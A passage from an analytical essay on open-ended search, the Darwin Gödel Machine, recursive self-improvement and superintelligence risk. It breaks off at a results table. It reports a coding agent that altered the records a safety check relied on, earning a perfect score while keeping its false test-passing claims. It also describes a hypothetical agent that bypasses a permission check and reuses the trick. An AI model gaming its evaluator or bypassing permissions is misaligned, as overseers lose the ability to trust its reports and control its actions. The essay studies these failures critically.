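However, the claim may be circular. *Abandoning Objectives* defines a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time, so objective-based searches fail on deceptive problems by definition. The claim is empirical only if there is a separate way to tell how ambitious an objective is. Two mazes, a walking robot and six pictures are too few to establish it, and the ease with which gradient descent copied the skull is evidence against it. Lehman and Stanley were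 more cautious in 2011 than Stanley has sometimes been since. They wrote that it would be wrong to conclude that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

The goal-directed searches in these experiments were also very simple. They could compare scores but not plan. A person with a map of the harder maze would walk away from the goal at first, because the map shows that the detour leads there. The searches failed in the maze because they always chose whatever looked closest to the goal, and an agent can have a goal without doing that. Stanley would answer that nobody has a map of future inventions. That may well be right, but the evidence for it comes from the history of vacuum tubes and computers rather than from the maze experiments.

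Lehman and Stanley did have a goal in the maze experiments, which was to find a robot that could get through the maze. They checked whether each robot had done so, and they used novelty search because it was the best way to find one that could.

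## Whether superhuman AI needs open-ended search

In the maze experiments, open-ended search was a useful way to reach a goal. Hughes and colleagues go much further, claiming that no AI can become superhuman without it.

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an AI that outdoes them must be capable of it too.
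3. Training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to supply this ability.
4. The AI will therefore have to create, test and correct its own knowledge, using some source of evidence.

### What follows from the definition

By their definition, a system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps surprising the observer and the observer keeps learning from it. Neither property follows from being better than people at a wide range of tasks. A machine that never changes could perform surgery, translate novels, forecast the weather and do a thousand other present-day jobs better than anyone alive. It would fit the description in step 1, but its work would come from the same range every year, so an observer would eventually find nothing new in it.

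The conclusion does follow if endless invention is one of the tasks. That is reasonable to expect of a superintelligence, but then the claim that it must be open-ended adds very little to that assumption. The substance of the argument is in steps 3 and 4, which are about how anyone could build such a machine.

The definition also doesn't exclude systems that pursue objectives, as AlphaGo shows. Hughes and colleagues suggest four overlapping routes to more general open-ended systems. The first is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward. One of their examples is Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model proposes its next task, and Voyager saves each verified skill in a library for later use. An agent could work this way to serve a final goal, so the argument that superhuman AI needs open-ended search, even if correct, does not refute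 the first step of the risk argument.

### What fixed data can supply

Hughes and colleagues argue against relying on fixed data because an observer who had learned the distribution of a language model's training data would find nothing new in the model's output. They qualify this heavily. People can't remember everything in the data, so a model may look open-ended to them anyway. Developers retrain models on new material, and users put new material into prompts, which in principle "breaks the logic" of this argument. Hughes and colleagues also accept that any future superintelligence will have learned from some body of data that someone could in theory have collected beforehand. They claim only that nobody is likely to do this efficiently, because there is seldom a neat and complete record of how ideas develop.

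Another difficulty is that a real observer has limited time to think. A network that learned to multiply from a finite set of examples can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but anyone else who can multiply could predict its answers. Proofs are harder to predict. The axioms fit on a page and determine which theorems follow from them, yet someone who knows the axioms may still be unable to find a hard proof. Mathematicians are often surprised by results that an ideal observer, able to work out every consequence of the axioms, would have foreseen. A system that learns from a fixed set of data could therefore still discover things that are new to people.

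AI companies no longer rely on fixed data alone. They usually train a language model to predict text and then reward it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. In the second stage the model learns from its own attempts, which is a modest version of step 4. This is some evidence for the claim Hughes and colleagues made in 2024 that training on passive data would soon reach its limits. But the reward for a correct answer is a fixed objective, like winning at Go.

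### Research mathematics in 2026

Mathematics now provides the best evidence of what such models can do. In May 2026 OpenAI shared a disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. An unreleased model had found it during an evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within weeks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models.

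On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is about the zeros of a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Two independent groups confirmed the result the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

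OpenAI posed 4,000 problems to its agents, so 372 solutions amount to a success rate of about 9 per cent, and it has not released data on the failures. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls for this kind of "denominator", because a few brilliant successes show what AI can do but not how often it does it. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with Lean code, and Lean guarantees only what the code states. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution.

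It is also unclear how original the proofs are. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis used many ideas people had already toyed with. Claude's proof of the full hypothesis seemed to him to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to tell whether Claude's proof built a new theory or combined existing techniques. Tony Zador, who points out that he is not a mathematician, is less impressed. His *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching further ahead than any person could.

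If the companies trained these models in the usual way, training toward fixed objectives can produce discoveries that the best mathematicians had failed to make for generations. This is strong evidence against the view that objectives prevent ambitious discovery. It is weaker evidence against Hughes and colleagues' view, since they could describe learning by trial and error as open-ended. Mathematics is also far broader than Go but shares its advantage that a program can determine for certain whether an attempt succeeded, which no program can do for a new drug or an economic policy.

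The Riemann proof is also an awkward case for the definition. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify it, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". If people can't learn from a series of such proofs, the series is not open-ended for them, even if the proofs are far beyond human ability. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight. Mathematicians may still get some from this one, which one team has already compressed to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026). But people don't have to understand a machine's invention, such as a code-breaking algorithm, for it to work.

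Some discovery systems combine an objective with the kind of diversity Stanley recommends. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, then scores each new version with a fixed test written by a person. Like MAP-Elites, it keeps a varied archive instead of only the highest scorer, so a less successful program can still serve as a stepping stone to a better one. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. Measuring how much the archive contributes requires running the same system without it, as researchers did with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code.

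### Who chooses the problems

Proponents of open-endedness can reply that people still do the open-ended part. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Working mathematicians proposed the open problems in Epoch AI's collection, which admits only those whose solutions a computer can verify. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis. After he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that solving it was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he also directed Claude toward certain approaches during their six weeks of work, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

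Mathematicians value good questions as much as answers. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter about AI companies using open problems to test their models. They warned that the practice could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed the letter.

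There is less evidence about how well AI chooses research questions, and it is older. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers carry out project ideas in language processing, some from human experts and some from a language model. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, but afterwards the ratings of the model's ideas fell further. The model was better at proposing projects that sounded interesting than ones that turned out well. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

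Claude must also have chosen some questions for itself. A proof of 17 million lines contains many intermediate results, and Alpöge can't have picked them all, because he says he doesn't yet understand every argument. But these choices served a goal that a person had set, so they aren't evidence that Claude can find a worthwhile problem without a goal, which is the ability Stanley cares about.

The risk argument doesn't require an AI that can invent its own problems. A paperclip maximiser would only have to solve the problems that its goal creates, such as where to find iron and how to stop people interfering. The proponents' reply gives some support to the claim that a machine needs open-endedness to replace a whole scientific community, but it gives no reason to think that a superhuman solver of given problems would be safe.

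### A computer in 1844

Stanley also argues that open-ended search is necessary because nobody can foresee where discoveries will lead. In the Doom Debates episode, he and Shapira considered what would have happened if people had set out to build a computer in 1844, a century before the electronic computer ENIAC. Stanley thought they would have failed because they would have had no reason to explore the electrical curiosities that led to vacuum tubes. Shapira thought they would have failed only because they weren't intelligent enough, and that a superintelligence could have skipped vacuum tubes and gone straight to a modern design.

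The history doesn't fully support either side. Charles Babbage began designing a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s. He never finished it, as Stanley would expect, but he was able to pursue it as a goal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman say that the first computer used vacuum tubes, but Konrad Zuse's programmable computer, running in Berlin in 1941, used telephone relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. Telegraph engineers already had relays in the 1840s. A superintelligence in 1844 might therefore have built a slow computer out of telegraph parts, though it would still have needed to learn how to make thousands of relays work together reliably.

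Stanley and Shapira's disagreement involves three separate claims: that experiments are necessary, that goals don't help in choosing them, and that no mind can plan much better than people do.

Stanley is surely right that some experiments are necessary. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 alloys will work in a lamp, and nothing already known indicates which one. Someone who tests them one at a time will need about 512 tests on average, while someone who can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining alloys will need only ten. Intelligence greatly reduces the number of tests here, but can't reduce it to zero. Stanley could add that for an invention that is still far off, nobody has a list of candidates to start from, so even a brilliant experimenter might reduce the number of tests much less.

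In *What if our objective-driven culture is stifling our creativity?*, an interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, Stanley argues that following an interest is not random, because a scientist's sense of what is interesting draws on everything they have experienced, while the way to a distant goal is unclear. But a scientist can use the same experience to guess which work might help with a goal. Alpöge named the Riemann hypothesis as his ambition twelve years before he proved it. His success is a counterexample to the idea that ambitious objectives are self-defeating, although many other mathematicians had the same ambition and failed. His route does fit Stanley's account, because he used language models, which other people had developed for other purposes and which look nothing like number theory.

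Stanley could also say that the goal had become modest, with all its stepping stones in place. This seems right for another of OpenAI's results, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no similar groundwork for the rest of the problem, which he guesses is "pretty far off".

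With the Riemann hypothesis, however, experts couldn't tell that the stepping stones were in place. Zador recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. In October Tao said the hypothesis was beyond current AI and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. As Stanley would expect, people didn't foresee the path, but aiming at the goal still worked.

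**Planning.** The mathematical results count against Stanley's guess that people may be near the peak of planning ability. Keating said of OpenAI's October proof that people might have lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put the familiar ideas together. Planning includes keeping a very long argument coherent, and machines now seem to do this better than people in mathematics, where the rules are fixed and a program can check each step. The results don't show that machines could outplan a general or a politician, who has to deal with opponents and with facts nobody knows.

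The risk argument depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how well a machine can plan. A superintelligence that needed experiments could run them, so the need would slow it down but not make it harmless. The delay could still matter a great deal, because laboratories and factories take time to build and are hard to hide. If goals were no use for choosing experiments, a company that wanted discoveries would have less reason to build a machine with a final goal, but a machine that already had one could still choose its experiments out of curiosity. A limit on planning close to the human level would do more to weaken the claim that a superintelligence could defeat people. Even then, humanity might be unable to resist a large number of fast machines that each planned only as well as a capable person.

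### Situations that nobody foresaw

In *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025), Lehman, Stanley and three colleagues give a different reason to want something like evolution. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can assign odds. They argue that reinforcement learning neglects Knight's kind of uncertainty because it trains an agent as if the future will resemble the situations its designers set up. Evolution has no foresight either, but it kept producing varied lineages, and those alive today descend from ones that survived ice ages, new predators and new diseases.

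Go illustrates the weakness they describe. Researchers searched for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs were superhuman at ordinary play but lost to strategies unlike those in the games they had learned from.

This supports the worry about reinforcement learning, but it is less clear that open-endedness would solve the problem. Hughes and colleagues count programs like AlphaZero as open-ended and cite these defeats to show that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". Evolution has also made life as a whole robust, but not each species, and most species have died out. A population can survive a surprise that kills nearly all its members, but that is little help to a single machine whose goal is to keep running.

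A superintelligence could imitate evolution by keeping many different versions of itself or its plans, and a final goal would give it a good reason to do so. If it relied on one version and one plan, people might still find a simple way to beat it, as the amateurs did at Go.

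## Open-ended search in self-improving AI

Some researchers already keep many versions of an AI system to improve it. Jeff Clune, who helped create MAP-Elites and POET, made a general case for this kind of work in 2019. He argued that most AI researchers were looking for the parts of intelligence one at a time and hoping that somebody would later fit them together. He proposed instead an *AI-generating algorithm*, a search that would produce general AI much as evolution produced human intelligence. It would look for better network designs and ways of learning, and it would invent the tasks its AIs learned on, as POET does for walking robots.

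Clune's paper discussed safety concerns specific to this approach. One concern is that people who run a successful search might have a general AI before they understand how it works, whereas engineers who assemble a machine have at least chosen its parts.

The search could also speed itself up if it produced AIs that were good at AI research. I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, including the way it is improved.

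### A coding agent that edits itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to combine recursive self-improvement with open-ended search. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead and keep an archive of past versions.

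The search starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model never changes. The agent can change only the code around the model, including the agent's tools, instructions and the order of its steps.

1. The program chooses a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores on a set of coding tasks and agents that have had few children, but every agent has some chance.
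2. The parent's test logs go to a model, which proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which creates a child.
4. The program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

Suppose the first step selected each agent with a probability exactly proportional to its score divided by its number of children. An agent that solves 40 per cent of the tasks and has four children would have a weight of 10. One that solves 20 per cent and has one child would have a weight of 20, so the program would choose the weaker agent twice as often.

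The last step is a constraint in Stanley's sense, since a child needs only to work and be able to make further changes. But the first step favours high scores on coding tasks, so the search also has an objective. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a truly open-ended version might change its tasks as it runs.

### What the archive added

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix problems in existing Python projects, while Polyglot contains shorter tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one part of the method removed or changed.

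| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always change the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always branch from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The improvements were fairly ordinary engineering. One agent learned to replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best.

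The Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. This is still a large gain, but luck probably contributed to the best agent's 38 per cent on the 50 tasks, since that was the highest score among dozens of agents on a small test.

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but this comparison exaggerates the value of open-endedness. That version had to build on its latest change even if the change had made it worse, whereas a sensible programmer would undo such a change. The version that always branches from the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the full method beat it by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Those gains came from sometimes branching from agents that were not the best so far. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two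 agents that scored lower than their parents.

This is better evidence for stepping stones than the harder maze, since nobody designed the coding tasks to be deceptive. It is not conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues give a single figure for each comparison run. However, they ran the full method three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The last row of the table concerns recursion. When the original agent wrote all the changes, scores rose early and then levelled off. Letting improved agents write the changes added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. It also produced fewer broken agents, as 51 per cent of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent wrote the changes. So agents that got better at coding apparently also got better at improving agents, which is a small but real case of recursive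 self-improvement.

The agents couldn't retrain their language model or change how the search chose parents and managed the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer one.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence that the discoveries carry over to other models is mixed. When they switched the SWE-bench agents to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks and the starting agent solved 19 per cent. With the same model, the evolved Polyglot agent solved 36.8 per cent and the starting one 35.6 per cent. They count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gain of about one point is hardly an improvement. Some of what the search found on Polyglot may have compensated for weaknesses in the original model.

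### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the search to try to fix a fault in the model, which sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed when it hadn't run any. An automatic check looked for signs of this in each agent's records and gave the agent a score of up to 2.

One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it still had the fault. Despite instructions not to, it had altered the records that the check used, so the check no longer detected the fault. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating happened more often when they left it visible.

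The agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Its new code keeps the records in a tidier format, a change a programmer might make without thinking about the check. But the search would favour the change whatever the reason for it, because it measures only the score.

An ordinary search with the same faulty check would have had the same problem, and might have done worse. A search that always branches from the highest scorer would have built every later agent on the one with the perfect score, whereas the archive kept the agent with the partial repair as a possible parent. But a search that tries many different changes also has more chances to find one that defeats the check.

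Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. They are confident that the work was always safe, but say scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

### Faults that later versions inherit

A fault in a self-improving system may also affect later versions. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) imagine two coding agents that both bypass a permission check to finish a job. The first keeps no record of what it did. The second saves the trick as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the job and uses the trick again. A later model trained on the second agent's work may then learn to do the same.

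Gong and colleagues describe such systems with three components. Let $S_t$ be everything that persists after $t$ rounds, such as the model, its memory and its tools. An updater $U_t$ proposes changes to it, and an evaluator $J_t$ guides the choice of one of them, $\Delta_t^{\star}$. The next version is

$$S_{t+1}=F(S_t,\Delta_t^{\star}),$$

where $F$ is the operation of making the change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents are part of the updater, so the updater improves along with them, but people choose the evaluator and it stays the same throughout.

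Safety could get worse even if nothing selects against it. Suppose each change has a 2 per cent chance of damaging a safeguard, and nobody repairs it. After 50 changes in one line of descent, the chance that the safeguard is still intact is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent. If agents also score higher without the safeguard, selection will remove it sooner.

Some experiments have found evidence of this kind of decline. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 study, looked at agents that changed their own models, memories, tools or working procedures. It found that accumulated memories could weaken an agent's safety training, and that agents could introduce security holes when they made and reused tools. Gong and colleagues describe later work on specific ways the decline can happen. For example, a test called EAL-Bench links unauthorised actions to false memories of having permission. Research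 on "subliminal learning" found that one model could pass a trait to another through generated data in which the trait was not visible.

Many of these results concern a single step, such as one round of training or one corrupted memory. Gong and colleagues say that a change in behaviour under particular training conditions does not establish drift across updates, and that similar failures in several descendants do not prove inheritance, because the failures may have some other shared cause. A researcher has to trace the changes from version to version. None of the examples depends on open-endedness. To find out whether open-endedness makes drift worse, someone could repeat the comparisons Zhang and colleagues made between different kinds of search, and measure the resulting agents' safety as well as their coding scores.

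Newer systems put more of the process under the search's control. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with all its descendants. This gives credit to stepping stones, since an agent that scores badly may still have excellent descendants. It also lets the search optimise for a stepping stone's promise, which Stanley would probably distrust.

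### Recursive and Sakana AI

Clune also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to automate AI research and then other sciences. Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, leads it. The other co-founders are Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian, Tim Shi and Tim Rocktäschel, who worked on Hughes and colleagues' paper at Google DeepMind. According to GV, Google's venture capital firm and one of the company's main investors, four employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune.

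Recursive announced itself in May 2026 with a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. In its announcement, the company called recursive self-improvement through "open-ended algorithms" the fastest path to superintelligence. It had published no concrete technical results by then, so the case for its approach rested on the founders' earlier work.

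GV says that Recursive's system will identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. The benchmarks are the important difference from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which people supplied the coding tasks. A system that writes its own benchmarks has some control over what counts as an improvement.

Conitzer notes that Recursive promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website. GV mentions the founders' commitment to safety and their earlier work on rainbow teaming, a method that searches for varied prompts that make a model misbehave. These are statements of intent and relevant experience. To make a commitment that outsiders could check, Recursive would have to state, for example, what result would make it stop.

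Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose researchers helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and has produced more results so far. In 2024 it used language models to invent a new method of training language models on people's preferences. In 2025 its program ShinkaEvolve designed a new training signal for a type of large model. Both inventions changed how models learn, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do. The company says ShinkaEvolve also solved complex optimisation problems with only 150 samples. Another Sakana AI system, The AI Scientist, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. The company published that work in *Nature* in March 2026.

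Sakana AI says it wants the most sample-efficient self-improvement, which would learn a lot from few trials, so that countries without enormous data centres could use it. That would be good for competition, but it would also make dangerous self-improvement harder to prevent, because governments could no longer find it by looking for the largest data centres.

The company is unusually frank about its failures. It mentions changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints, and calls these the central engineering problem. It promises to publish its work openly. Publication helps other researchers find mistakes, but it doesn't limit what the company will build and may help others build the same thing.

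### How close the loop is to running by itself

A system can help improve itself and still need people to keep the process going. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "self-improvement" for a process that runs without continuing human supervision and in which each round builds on the last. Even this definition does not require the gains to continue.

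Suppose an improvement of size 1 makes possible a further improvement of size $r$, which makes possible another of size $r^2$, and so on, with no additional help from people. If $r$ is less than 1, the total is

$$1+r+r^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The process stops after doubling the original improvement if $r=0.5$, and after increasing it fivefold if $r=0.8$. It sustains itself only if $r$ is at least 1. Real research is much messier, but the example shows that AI can greatly speed up AI research without setting off an explosion, and that a small change in $r$ can make a big difference when $r$ is near 1.

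*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) examines 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers concern the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and a person who checks the results. Fully closed loops are rare. Chen and colleagues think the most consequential kind is one in which the system also rewrites its own definition of "better".

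Chen and colleagues think that evaluation is the main bottleneck. Self-improvement works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and worst when there is no check besides the model's own judgment. In one study of literary translation, for example, revisions mostly improved style and terminology, and improved accuracy less consistently. Someone also has to choose which problems are worth working on. A better checker doesn't help with that choice, but Stanley's notion of interestingness is meant to. Chen and colleagues can see only what companies publish, so their survey may omit the most advanced systems.

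Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

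METR's main estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, 1.9 times, is based on Anthropic's own index of test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

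Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing this evidence could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

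METR's finding is nevertheless the best evidence that AI now substantially speeds up AI research at a leading company, but it is much weaker evidence that the process could sustain itself. Staff told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant and that its fully independent contributions were less important, though these might soon matter more. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

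Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation and allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 per cent chance that an AI will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The article adds that some of the work is hard to automate, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

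Some critics think the companies exaggerate. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that talk of slowing down sounded like marketing before a stock-market listing (*OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*). In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that people have used AI models to help build the next models for years, and that researchers' attempts to have AI improve AI have brought minor improvements but not big creative leaps. METR's report is a fairly good answer to the charge of marketing, since METR is independent. It is only a partial answer to Thickstun, because a company can double its speed through many minor improvements alone.

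Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, ran a small test in which he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, with the computing power available to an ordinary user. The resulting model was poor, but the AI did all the work after a single request, and then tried various ways to improve the model when he asked. He concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, though this doesn't establish that it can come up with radically new ideas.

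Conitzer is more worried that nobody knows what a successful loop would lead to. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks people disagreed so widely because they had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much better version of today's AI, which mostly stays on computers. Others imagined an AI that runs its own factories, or one whose ideas people can't understand at all. He doesn't know how anyone would argue that one of these is more likely than the others.

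### Open-endedness, the objective and speed

The failure that Zhang and colleagues observed came from the objective. The search scored agents with a faulty check, so an agent got a perfect score without solving the problem. Gong and colleagues' example of the saved trick is similar, because the evaluator rewards finished jobs without checking how the agent finished them. A search that kept no archive and did not reward novelty could fail in the same two ways.

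Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a separate danger, raised by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought. He thinks very fast progress would leave too little time to deal with any of the other risks. At 1.9 times the old rate, advances that used to take two years take less than 13 months, but parliaments don't pass laws any faster. This argument does not depend on how the companies get their results. METR describes Anthropic's staff as using AI as an assistant in ordinary research, and nothing in the reported findings suggests that the acceleration came from an archive of self-modifying agents.

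AI development could accelerate greatly even before it is fully automated. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility.

Open-ended search adds to the danger mainly by making self-improvement work better. If the ten-point gap on SWE-bench is typical, a company that uses an archive will get further than one that always builds on its best system, and will reach dangerous abilities sooner. A better language model or more computers would have the same indirect effect.

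Open-ended search would contribute more directly to superintelligence risk if systems began to write their own benchmarks, as Recursive plans. With a fixed test, people can see whether this year's version is more honest or more careful than last year's. If each version sets the test for the next, scores can rise every year while honesty gets worse. People could still keep a separate test, but it would cover only what they thought to include, and an open-ended system is likely to acquire abilities that its designers did not anticipate.

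Such a process could also change the AIs' goals. In Bostrom's account, an AI with a final goal would try to build successors that share it. In a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine, no single agent has that much control, because the program chooses the parents and keeps any child that works. The goals that spread would be those of the agents with the best scores and the most successful descendants. Those goals might be better or worse than the original ones, and the coding scores would not show which.

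## Ways to steer open-ended search, and their limits

If a system writes its own benchmarks, people need another way to steer it. Researchers have proposed ways to influence what an open-ended search tries, limit what it may keep, or let a person or another AI step in. They have tested few of these for safety.

### A language model as the judge of interest

Formulas for interestingness tend to be easy to satisfy with something uninteresting, such as Yudkowsky's cipher machine. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model instead of a formula. Such models learn from vast amounts of text in which people write about what interests or bores them, so they may have picked up the distinction without anyone defining it.

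OMNI trains an agent on many tasks in a simulated world, repeating these steps.

1. It measures the agent's learning progress on each task, meaning how much its success rate has changed recently. A falling rate counts too, so the agent goes back to skills it is forgetting. Tasks with more progress get more weight.
2. It tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and asks which others people would find interesting to learn next.
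3. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. It draws training tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

Suppose "collect eight pieces of wood" has a weight of 5, "make a stone pickaxe" 3, and "collect nine pieces of wood" 2. An agent that chose tasks by learning progress alone would spend 70 per cent of its time collecting wood. If the model classifies both wood tasks as boring, their weights fall to 0.005 and 0.002, and the agent spends more than 99 per cent of its time on the pickaxe.

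Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter (a two-dimensional version of Minecraft), BabyAI (a small grid of rooms), and AI2-THOR (a realistic simulated kitchen). In Crafter, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, interesting (of 15) | Crafter, interesting or repetitive (of 105) | BabyAI (of 1,364) | AI2-THOR (no fixed total) |
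|---|---|---|---|---|
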